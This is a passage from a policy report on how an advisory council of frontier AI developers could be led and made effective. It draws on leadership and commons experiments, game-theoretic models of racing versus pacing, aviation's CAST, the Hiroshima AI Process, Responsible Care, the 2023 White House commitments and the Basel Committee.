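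Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, an article they published in final form in 2007, put students in Cleveland and Barcelona into "firms" of four employees and a manager. In each of 30 rounds, every employee chose an effort level, E, of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and earned:

200 − 5E + B × (the lowest effort in the firm)

B is a bonus rate, which started at 6. At that rate, each employee earns 240 if all four choose 40, but only 200 if all choose 0. Moving up from 0 is difficult because an employee who goes from 0 to 10 loses 50 if any of the other three stays at 0, and gains just 10 if they all do the same. The move pays on average only if the chance that all three will join in is at least 5/6, or about 94 percent for each of them.

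After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the 86 firms. Managers then took over and could raise the bonus. In some firms they could also send messages, and in others employees could reply. Each additional channel increased effort and left both managers and employees better off. The most effective kinds of message raised managers' profits by more than 30 percent on average, while higher bonuses slightly reduced them. Good messages were simple. They asked for a specific high effort, explained that everyone would gain, and assured employees that they were well paid. Employees helped most by advising managers on how to address the other employees.

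*Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) reports a later experiment on whether it matters how a group gets its leader. It used 59 groups of five students and the same payoffs. After six rounds, some groups got a randomly chosen leader and others elected one. The leaders played like everyone else but could also send messages. The bonus rate either stayed at 6 or rose to 10. The table gives the average lowest effort in the last six rounds, out of a maximum of 40.

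| Bonus rate | No leader | Random leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at 6 | 0 | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| Rose to 10 | 5.2 | 30.3 | 38.7 |

Having a leader helped far more than a larger bonus did. Elected leaders did best because they sent more of the messages that worked. Voters had not picked abler people, and followers did not give more weight to the same words when an elected leader sent them.

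In the groups without a leader, nobody could send messages, so the table combines the benefit of having a leader with the benefit of being able to talk. This is an important limitation when applying the results to a council, whose members can talk freely even without a leader. Other experiments have tested communication among equals.

Blinder and Morgan avoided this problem by letting every group talk freely. They asked 252 Berkeley students to set interest rates for a simulated economy, first alone and then in groups of four or eight. Students scored points for keeping unemployment close to 5 percent and inflation close to 2 percent. In 22 of the 42 sessions, the student with the best individual score became the leader, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double.

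Groups scored roughly 9 to 10 points more than their members had scored alone, but those with a leader did no better than those without. Adjusted for members' ability, the estimated effect of a leader was −0.16 points, with a 95 percent margin of about 1.5 points either way. Any benefit from a leader was therefore small compared with the benefit of deciding together. Blinder and Morgan warn that strong leaders may have emerged in the groups that officially had none. If so, they compared appointed leaders with the informal kind that Freeman described, and groups with informal leaders did just as well on a task where everyone wanted the same result.

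People are also poor judges of how much a leader contributed. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, had groups play a coordination game for two or three rounds, then had a randomly chosen member urge the others to make the efficient choice. Small groups usually succeed at this game and large ones usually fail, and the speeches did little to change that. Players nevertheless attributed the difference to the quality of their leaders. A council may make the same mistake when it praises its chair after a good year or replaces its chair after a bad one.

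Leaders can also lead by acting first, rather than by giving speeches or running meetings. *Leadership in a Weak-Link Game* (Gillet, Cartwright and Van Vugt, 2009) found that leadership could help groups become more efficient over time, with no apparent difference between volunteers and randomly appointed leaders. Anthropic did not need a chair to try this kind of leadership when it committed to outside evaluators before its competitors had agreed to.

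### From students to chief executives

The group sizes match fairly well, since the accord has six signatories and the experiments used groups of four to eight. The incentives match less well. In a weak-link game, every player does best when all of them make the maximum effort, so a leader only has to convince them that the others will. Members of a council that shares warnings may be in a similar position. But developers considering a joint slowdown are each tempted to carry on while the others wait, and even a stirring message from the chair cannot remove that temptation.

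The experiments also leave out most of what Tallberg's chairs do. The students knew the payoffs, so nobody had to discover hidden limits, and they had no outsiders to deal with. They decided for themselves within about 90 minutes, whereas a chief executive who agrees to something in a meeting must still persuade a board, investors and engineers. Even without these obstacles, talking often failed. Brandts and colleagues report that in the 2007 study, 9 of the 27 groups whose managers could send messages had completely failed to coordinate by the last five rounds.

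The finding about elections probably applies best to an AI council, because it concerns how the office changes the holder's behaviour. An elected chair may feel obliged to work harder for the group. But the student leaders earned the same as their followers, whereas a developer's executive would still be working for one of the competitors. The chair would also have to choose carefully what to ask for. Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that leaders protected their credibility by withholding some advice that might have worked, which made the group more likely to follow their later recommendations.

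### Ways to share or replace the job

Two co-chairs, one from industry and one from government, can each stop the other from controlling the agenda. Tallberg lists co-chairs among the ways groups limit a chair's power, because each has a reason to watch the other. This suits a council whose main division is between companies and officials. It does less about rivalry among the companies, since the industry co-chair may work for one of them. A trade association or a company that uses AI could supply a co-chair with less at stake in the competition between developers.

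Rotation shares the advantages of the chair among members over time. Tallberg expects members to give a rotating chair considerable freedom, because each of them will have a turn. This arrangement depends on the council lasting. If six developers each served for a year, the last would wait five years, and in AI a company could lose its position at the frontier long before then. Monthly turns would be fairer, but a chair who serves for one meeting has little reason to follow up on that meeting's decisions. The council also loses knowledge and contacts at each handover.

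A neutral facilitator, such as an experienced mediator, is the best broker for competitors. Developers could tell the facilitator their limits without revealing them to rivals, and the facilitator could pass on only what was safe to disclose. Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis whom Tallberg quotes, believed that disputing parties could often do better if they gave up some control to let a mediator help. But a facilitator has no authority over absent or uncooperative members and may know too little about AI to notice a misleading technical claim. Whoever pays the facilitator's fee may also expect favours, so all members should share the cost.

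A strong secretariat has knowledge of the subject and a memory of earlier meetings, which a facilitator often lacks. It can also prepare drafts so that no developer has to. Tallberg points out that permanent officials have their own preferences and usually want their organisation's project to advance. In an AI council, that would probably mean more ambitious safety recommendations than the most reluctant member wanted. Most developers might prefer this bias to a competitor's, because it is known and affects them all fairly evenly.

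None of the four covers all three jobs well. A workable combination for rival developers might have co-chairs to approve the agenda and speak in public, a facilitator for difficult negotiations, and a secretariat for the work between meetings. The charter could also require the secretariat to publish who proposed each agenda item, which would make an informal elite easier to see.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

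American aviation has the most encouraging example of companies and officials sharing leadership. In 1996, two airliners crashed shortly after take-off. The ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, and the crash of TWA flight 800 off Long Island killed 230. The following year, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore called on government and industry to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry then created the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and gave it a matching goal.

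CAST has one co-chair from industry and one from government. It cannot give orders to its members, which include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA and NASA.

Its method starts with a joint team of specialists, who study the reports on one type of crash, reconstruct the chain of events in each, and list measures that might have prevented the crash. Specialists then estimate how much each measure would reduce risk and how practical it is. The full group chooses measures by consensus, and members voluntarily carry out their parts. Another team tracks progress and checks the data for new dangers.

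One early subject was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realizing where it is. One remedy was a device that compares the aircraft's position with a digital map and warns the pilots of high ground ahead. Ranking the measures also settled much of the agenda. A co-chair who wanted to favour a low-ranked measure had to explain why it ranked low.

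CAST reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The National Aeronautic Association awarded CAST the Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation prize, for the reduction. The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with CAST, although the figure is often cited as proof that voluntary cooperation works.

Regulation may explain much of it. In 2000 the FAA required terrain warning systems on most turbine-powered passenger aircraft and gave operators until 2005 to install them. Airlines that adopted the system voluntarily may have saved lives earlier, but the rule made the rest install it too. The rule and the voluntary plan supported each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

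Flying was also becoming safer elsewhere. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has estimated that passenger deaths on airlines worldwide fell from one per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, a drop of about 52 percent. The comparison is rough because the periods differ from CAST's, the world total includes the United States, and foreign airlines adopted some of the same measures. It still suggests that a large part of the American improvement would have happened without CAST.

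Chance matters too, since a single crash can dominate the figures for a year. If the starting point gives much weight to a bad year like 1996, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The end point was also fortunate, because American airlines had no passenger deaths in 2007 or 2008, but a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

The best evidence for CAST is that some of the types of accident it worked on, including controlled flight into terrain, became very rare among American airlines. The good record also lasted well beyond 2008, until a collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. CAST probably contributed substantially, though nobody can say how much of the 83 percent is due to it. How much is due to having co-chairs is even less certain, and the experiment by Weber and colleagues is a reason not to assume it is a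 lot.

An AI council could copy CAST's co-chairs more easily than the conditions they worked in. Airlines seldom compete on safety, and one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers too. Independent government investigators establish what happened in each accident and publish their findings, so CAST's members can start from the same facts. No comparable body investigates AI incidents. Co-chairs of an AI council would first have to get the members, including the company responsible, to agree on what had gone wrong.

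### Rotation in the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 presidency passes to a different member each year, and that member hosts the meetings and proposes the priorities. Japan held it in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at that May's summit. Japan pushed the work forward to a deadline, and by 30 October, about five months later, the G7 leaders had endorsed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each has eleven points, which include testing for risks before release, reporting publicly on a model's limits, and sharing information about incidents.

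Rotation then created the risk Tallberg describes, that work started under one chair would lapse under the next. Italy kept the process going when it took over in 2024. Canada followed in 2025, and its summit gave more attention to the adoption of AI and its economic benefits. A process that depended only on the presidency could have faded at that point.

The OECD provided continuity as the process went through three chairs. Its staff supplied the G7 with analysis in 2023, and in 2024 they tested a questionnaire on how companies apply the code. The OECD opened the reporting system in February 2025 and published the first answers that April, from about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

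Japan's persistence is another explanation. In May 2024, after its presidency had ended, Japan launched a "Friends Group" of several dozen countries that support the process. A former chair with a strong interest in a project can keep promoting it after leaving office, and the OECD might have given the work less attention if no member government had cared about it.

The reporting system that survived is also modest. Companies take part voluntarily and describe their own practices, and the OECD does not verify their answers. A secretariat could collect the reports year after year while each new presidency ignored them. A council that rotates its chair could reduce this risk by requiring each incoming chair to put the previous year's unfinished work on the first meeting's agenda.

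## When talk is enough and when it is not

A council without decision authority can change what its members know and what they expect of one another, but not what they gain by breaking an agreement. Talk can therefore be enough when each developer would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Talk is much less reliable when a developer would gain most by racing while the others waited. Discouraging cheating then requires something besides discussion, such as a penalty or a believable threat of legislation.

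### When each developer would wait if the others did

Suppose six developers each decide whether to race ahead or to "pace", which means delaying their next large training run until it passes agreed safety checks. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| Developer's choice | All five others pace | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
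| Race | 3 | 2 |

A developer that races while everyone else waits earns 3, not 4, because its rushed model might cause an accident that hurts the developer itself. A developer that waits while a rival races earns 0, because it loses time and the industry is no safer.

If all six developers pace, each gets 4, and any one that raced instead would get 3. If all six race, each gets 2, and any one that paced alone would get 0. Both outcomes are stable, so the developers could all end up racing even though they would all prefer that everyone pace.

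Let q be the chance that all five others pace. Pacing earns 4q on average, and racing earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so pacing is better when q is more than 2/3. If the others decide independently and each paces with probability p, then q equals p⁵, and p must exceed about 0.92 for pacing to be better. A developer that thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to pace sees only a 59 percent chance that all five will, so it races. At 95 percent, the chance is 77 percent, so it paces. A council that raised developers' trust in each other from 90 to 95 percent would change the outcome without any power to compel them.

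Promises alone may not raise trust that far. A developer that secretly plans to race still prefers the others to pace, since its payoff is then 3 instead of 2, so it would promise to pace whatever it intended to do. Evidence of what each company is preparing is more convincing, though exchanging training schedules carries an antitrust risk.

The council can also make the decisions less independent. The 92 percent requirement arises because any of five separate decisions could go wrong. If all the developers agree to wait whenever a particular public test gives a bad result, and each believes the others will treat that result the same way, they are more likely to make the same choice. A specific trigger like this would help more than a general promise to be careful. In the extreme case where the other five either all pace or all race, a developer needs just over 67 percent confidence in the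 group.

### When racing pays whatever the others do

If the payoff for racing while the others all pace rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because being first with a better model outweighs the risk of an accident, racing is always the better choice. It earns 5 instead of 4 if the others all pace, and 2 instead of 0 if they don't. Every developer therefore races and gets 2, although all of them could have had 4. Economists call this a social dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rivals will pace does better by racing. If the game is played only once and the developers care only about these payoffs, the council's discussions can't change the result.

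Repetition can. Suppose the developers face the same choice with each new generation of models, and agree to pace until somebody races, after which they will all race for good. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

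4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A developer that values the next round even half as much as this one would therefore keep its word.

This result depends on the other developers noticing cheating quickly. If they need four rounds to discover it, the cheater earns 5 four times, and δ must be at least 0.76. The result also assumes that cheating brings no lasting advantage. If one early race put a developer so far ahead that it earned 4 in every later round instead of 2, no δ below 1 would be high enough. And if everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so every developer races. That removes the reason to pace in the round before, and so on back to the first.

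A milder response to cheating is to exclude the member who cheats. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007) examines when reputation alone can enforce agreements in a community whose members deal only with those who have never wrongly broken one. In a council, the threat of exclusion would work only if exclusion hurt the member. A small developer might suffer badly without the other members' warnings, but the company with the best model would lose less.

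A penalty can work even in a single round. Let x be the expected penalty for racing, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If x is below 1, the penalty changes nothing. If x is above 2, pacing is better whatever the others do. Between 1 and 2, trust matters again, because pacing is better only if q, the chance that all the others will pace, exceeds 2 − x. For example, a fine of 3 with a 50 percent chance of detection gives x = 1.5, so q must exceed 50 percent. A penalty in this range can be enough if the council helps developers trust one another to pace.

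### Which game the developers are in

The best argument that AI developers are in the first game is that one company's accident can hurt the rest. After the Hugging Face attack, all the large laboratories faced harder questions about their own tests. Amodei, Altman and Musk have since supported a slower pace of development, and OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals.

This evidence doesn't settle which game the developers are in. Every developer prefers 4 to 2 in both games, so we would expect public support for a joint slowdown in either. OpenAI paused after a failure in its own systems, and a company that stops to repair a dangerous model may be giving up little that it could have used safely. Better evidence would be a developer that waited even though it could race safely and knew that its rivals were waiting. The frontier developers have never all paused together,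 so no one has been able to test this.

The argument for the second game starts with the value of being ahead. A better model attracts customers, investors and researchers, and if it also speeds up work on the next model, the lead may grow. The harm from an accident falls partly on people outside the company, so the company gives it less weight than a government would.

Kupor objects that no kill switch would stop other countries, and some people take this as proof that developers must race. The objection applies to both games. If a foreign developer is at the frontier and certain to race, q is zero, and pacing fails even for companies that would gladly have waited. The objection is weaker if the foreign developer is too far behind to affect the payoffs.

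The game probably changes with the subject, since a company has more to gain by cheating on a delayed release than by hiding a flaw in a common sandbox. Developers also differ. A leader with a reputation to protect might have the first set of payoffs, while a struggling rival that needs a breakthrough might have the second. One such rival is enough to break an agreement, because the other five will also race if they expect it to race.

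When the subject is restraint, founders would do better to plan for the second game. If they wrongly plan for it, they will have paid for monitoring that nobody needed, but if they wrongly plan for the first game, the developers that keep their word will get 0.

### Experiments on promises and penalties

Real people cooperate more than the second game predicts. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared three conditions: discussion alone, penalties alone, and one discussion followed by repeated chances to penalize others. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results from this line of experiments, including a later one in which groups could choose their own penalties.

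In each round, participants received 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between a safe investment, which paid five cents a token, and a common pool, which worked like a shared fishery. The pool could pay more, but heavy investment reduced the return for everybody, so each person had a reason to invest more than was good for the group. After ten rounds, the experimenters let some groups talk face to face before each decision. Participants still decided anonymously and learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who.

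| Condition | Tokens per round | Share of maximum earnings | Rate of breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion or penalties | 10 | 37% | No agreement |
| No discussion or penalties | 25 | −3% | No agreement |
| Repeated discussion | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Repeated discussion | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Penalties only | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | No agreement |
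| One discussion, then penalties | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not given |
| Group agreed on its own rules and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group could have done so but did not | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Discussion helped a great deal, and more than penalties did on their own, although standard theory predicted that it would make no difference. Participants were angry when the total showed that someone had cheated, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the cheater to comply again. Many people apparently dislike breaking a promise. If that discomfort subtracts more than 1 from the 5 for racing in the second pacing game, the result is below 4, and talk can solve the game.

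Discussion helped less when participants had more tokens and so had more to gain by cheating. Penalties without discussion led to retaliation, which might also happen among rival companies. Participants had to pay a fee to fine someone else, and a few who had been fined took "blind revenge" on members with low investments, whom they suspected of fining them.

The impressive result for groups that wrote their own rules comes from only four groups, and just two groups declined to write any. Each group chose whether to write rules, so the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

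A wider review, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), combined 45 earlier results and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average case with communication was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those without it. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. A council's founders could reasonably conclude that members should meet in person and not rely on circulated papers.

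The benefit may not carry over from individuals to companies. A student who breaks a promise has to face the people who heard it, whereas a company can replace the executive who made it. Each token in the experiments was also worth only cents, yet the shift from 10 to 25 tokens raised the rate of cheating from 5 to 13 percent.

Differences between members create another difficulty. *Covenants before the swords*, a study of unequal groups, found that most could reach agreements if they could talk, but tended to choose equal outcomes over the most productive ones. Six developers might likewise accept the same limit on computing power because it looks fair, even if a different division would cost less for the same safety. Groups in the study that talked first used far fewer penalties, while those that started with penalties were less likely to reach an agreement afterwards. Council members who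 begin by accusing each other may therefore find it hard to make commitments later.

Ostrom found support for self-government outside the laboratory as well. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers who ran their own crude systems of mud, rock and timber got better harvests than those served by modern concrete systems run by national agencies. Self-governing groups like these usually chose rules that were easy to understand and monitor. AI developers cannot see into one another's data centres the way farmers can see who is taking water, so an AI council would do better with a rule that outsiders can check, such as no public release before an evaluator's report appears, than with one about the details of internal training.

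### How a threat of legislation changes the game

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that negotiators cooperate more readily when they expect government to act if they fail, a condition known as the "shadow of hierarchy". Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to self-regulation by European industries, where companies made environmental promises partly to avoid legislation. The government only has to convince the companies that they would be worse off if they failed, and doesn't have to join the talks or approve the result.

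The pacing game shows how large that burden must be. Suppose a race by any of the six developers could lead to a burdensome law on all six, and let x be the burden multiplied by the chance that the law passes. A developer then gets 4 if all six pace, 5 − x if it races alone, −x if it paces while another races, and 2 − x if it races along with others. Pacing is the better choice when q exceeds 2/(1 + x). The table compares this with a penalty that falls only on developers that race.

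| Expected cost | Chance that all others pace needed if only racers pay | Chance needed if every developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pacing never pays | Pacing never pays |
| 1.5 | More than 50% | More than 80% |
| 2 | Anything above zero | More than 67% |
| 3 | None | More than 50% |

When the expected burden x is 2, the threat of a general law restores the 2/3 threshold of the first game, and the council's talk becomes useful again. A law with a burden of 4 would be enough if the developers thought it had a 50 percent chance of passing. If they put the chance at 10 percent, x would be 0.4 and they would race. A penalty on only the developers that race works better at every level that has any effect, because a developer that keeps its word isn't penalized when others cheat.

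The threatened law must also be worse for the companies than keeping their promises. A law that only made everyone pace would give each developer 4, rewarding them for failing to agree. Amodei and Altman have been asking for legislation, so the threat may not frighten them much. It would put more pressure on a company that expected to lose from regulation.

By early December 2026, the threat of regulation in the United States was fairly weak because Congress had passed no new law and the administration preferred voluntary measures. An advisory council formed under these conditions would have to rely more on its members' own interests than one formed while a bill was close to passing.

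### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry operated for years under a voluntary code with little enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the code, called Responsible Care, in October 1989. The trade journalist Nick Basta notes that some people regard it as an attempt to head off a wave of regulation. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes, finds them only in industries that the public or government considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, a description that many people would now apply to AI.

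Every association member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but did not say how large they should be. Companies graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

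King and Lenox tested whether membership made chemical companies cleaner in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They tracked the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted more poisonous chemicals more heavily, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, because a large fibre factory will normally pollute more than a small gas bottler even when it is well managed.

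In the main estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies or plants. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme had no measurable benefit for its members' emissions than that it made them worse.

Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership could help hide poor performance, because a dirty company looks much like a clean one when both display the same symbol. Similarly, a developer with weak controls would have the most to gain from joining an AI council alongside careful ones, particularly if the public took membership as a sign of safety.

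The study is only a partial measure of the programme because the codes covered more than emissions. Members may have made more progress on worker safety or emergency planning, and they may have reported their pollution more honestly. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Congress also tightened the law on toxic air pollution in 1990.

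The results are weaker evidence against the shadow of hierarchy itself, because members and non-members faced the same threat of new laws. If that threat led both groups to cut emissions, they would have improved at similar rates and the comparison would have missed the effect. The study does show that a shared code, regular meetings and mild peer pressure added little to whatever was already influencing the industry. King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where a regulator backed the industry's own programme.

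The chemical industry later strengthened Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the programme's defenders as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now required third-party checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view of what makes such programmes work: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can negotiate new rules. An advisory council could provide the forum and arrange the checks, but the pressure would have to come from elsewhere.

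### How far AI companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of a model. Like the 2026 accord, the commitments included no penalties for breaking them.

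Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest.

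The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The study included five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all except Musk's xAI, and those five averaged about 71 percent.

The answers to individual questions are more useful for judging a council than the totals are.

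| Promise | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats to model weights | 1 |
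| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to market them. Every company had also joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to give the government non-public information. Attendance at meetings is therefore a poor measure of whether a council works. Of the eight areas, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average for this area as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits their count of zeros.

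Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. This could mean that regular contact helps companies keep their promises, but the comparison can't separate that from two other explanations. The forum's six members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them. Wang and colleagues also gave members some points for membership itself, which they counted as evidence of sharing information on risks.

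The scores measure what companies made public, which may differ from what they did. A laboratory may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, because a full description would help thieves. The scores could also be too generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if other things they did worked against it, and 14 of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many because they made no models of that kind. The study also doesn't show how the companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing. Many already tested their models and published reports for their own reasons.

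Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and allow the public to check them, for example through a report six months after signing. A council could write such commitments and publish the reports without any decision authority. This would make broken promises easier to see, but it would not show how developers behave when keeping a promise puts them at a disadvantage. None of the eight commitments required a company to delay a model, so even OpenAI's score of 83 percent is a poor guide to what it would do if its rivals were holding back models and it could get ahead by releasing one.

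## Influence without binding power

Neither the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision nor the Internet Governance Forum can make binding decisions. Most large economies have still written much of the committee's work into law, while people who know the forum well disagree about whether it has changed any decisions. The difference comes largely from who the members are, what they promise in advance, and what someone must then do with the results. The European Union's AI Act provides for another kind of advisory body, a panel of scientists that cannot make decisions but can ask an enforcement office to examine a particular model.

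### How Basel standards become law

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a West German bank, disrupted international payments. Its best-known standards concern how much capital a bank needs, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The current set, Basel III, followed the 2008 financial crisis.

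The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives the committee no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions no legal force. The committee does have a chair, who serves a three-year term and may serve a second. A standard becomes law in four steps.

1. The committee publishes a draft and normally allows 90 days for comments.
2. Members adopt the standard by consensus. Each sends a senior official who should have the authority to commit their institution, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions.
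3. Each member puts the standard into domestic law through its own country's procedure, by a date the committee has set.
4. The committee publishes who has met the date, and reviews whether domestic rules match the standard.

All the legal force comes from the third step, as the output floor in Basel III shows. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and lower estimates reduce the capital they need. The floor stops a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure under a standard method. Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, the bank needs €4.8 billion of capital without the floor and €5.8 billion with it. The committee cannot require the bank to hold the extra €1 billion, so the requirement applies only once the bank's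 own country adopts the floor.

The officials who agree to standards on the Basel Committee often write, or at least draft, the rules at home. Members have also promised beforehand to adopt what the committee agrees, so a member that refuses is breaking its word, not just ignoring advice. The Bank for International Settlements provides the secretariat, and most of the professional staff are on temporary loan from the members. These staff presumably return home with a good understanding of the reasons for each standard.

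Members of the Basel Committee must also let it review their rules. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) graded eight of 14 components of the EU's rules "compliant" and four "largely compliant". The two lowest grades went to the rules on banks' credit-risk models and to an exemption that spared banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest possible.

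These reviews seem to have some effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws reviewers found in national rules, although some countries were slow. But this count gives a drafting error the same weight as a valuable exemption, and the EU has kept its derivatives exemption. The committee has since given the EU's grade a milder name, which is easier for finance ministers to accept. According to a note on the Basel Committee's handbook for reviewers, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), it renamed the grade "partially non-compliant" in October 2025 for greater clarity.

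### Late and partial adoption

The final parts of Basel III were due on 1 January 2023. The table gives the share of member jurisdictions where they were in effect in September of two later years. Most of the figures come from the Basel Committee (2025) and its update a year later.

| Part of Basel III | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | About 80% | About 85% |
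| Losses in the value of derivatives when the other party's credit worsens | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |
| All the final standards | About a third | 47% |

More than three and a half years after the deadline, fewer than half the members had finished adopting the revised rules. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that in September 2025 neither Turkey nor India had any of the rules in full effect. It is also the source for the table's figure of a third. The committee expects adoption to be nearly complete by mid-2027, since almost every member has announced a date of April 2027 or earlier.

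The United States matters most because its banks compete everywhere. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version of the rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, and the banks fought it hard. The replacement would modestly reduce the banking system's total capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, describes it as a rejection of the output floor that leaves the EU with difficult decisions. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reports that the rules were still pending in mid-November. On 1 December the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said she expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal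 and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

One country's delay encourages others to delay. The EU had most of Basel III in force from January 2025 but postponed the market-risk rules for two years, the longest its law allowed. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted three years of adjustments from January 2027, including a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would otherwise have to hold. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the Commission justified the change by saying other major jurisdictions were late and European banks had to compete with theirs. The regulators were much like AI developers who will slow down only if their rivals do. The Basel Committee's public record of who is late puts pressure on those countries, but it also gives banks in countries that are on time an argument for relief.

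It is hard to judge how much credit the committee deserves for the rules that countries did adopt. After 2008 most governments wanted banks to hold more capital anyway, and the committee's members would have written the new rules even without it. The committee may mainly have made those rules similar across countries. Still, countries outside the committee have widely copied its standards, which suggests that an agreed text is useful to a regulator with few staff.

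An AI council could copy several parts of this design. It could ask each developer to send someone with authority to commit the company. The regional policy lead Anthropic chose for the meeting at Buckingham Palace would not meet that requirement. Developers could also promise to adopt agreed practices by a set date. In one respect this would be easier for them than for central banks, because a company can change its own testing rules without persuading a parliament. But a developer, unlike a bank supervisor, may lose customers by being strict. The officials on an American council would also have little to adopt, since the Commerce Department's model reviews are voluntary.

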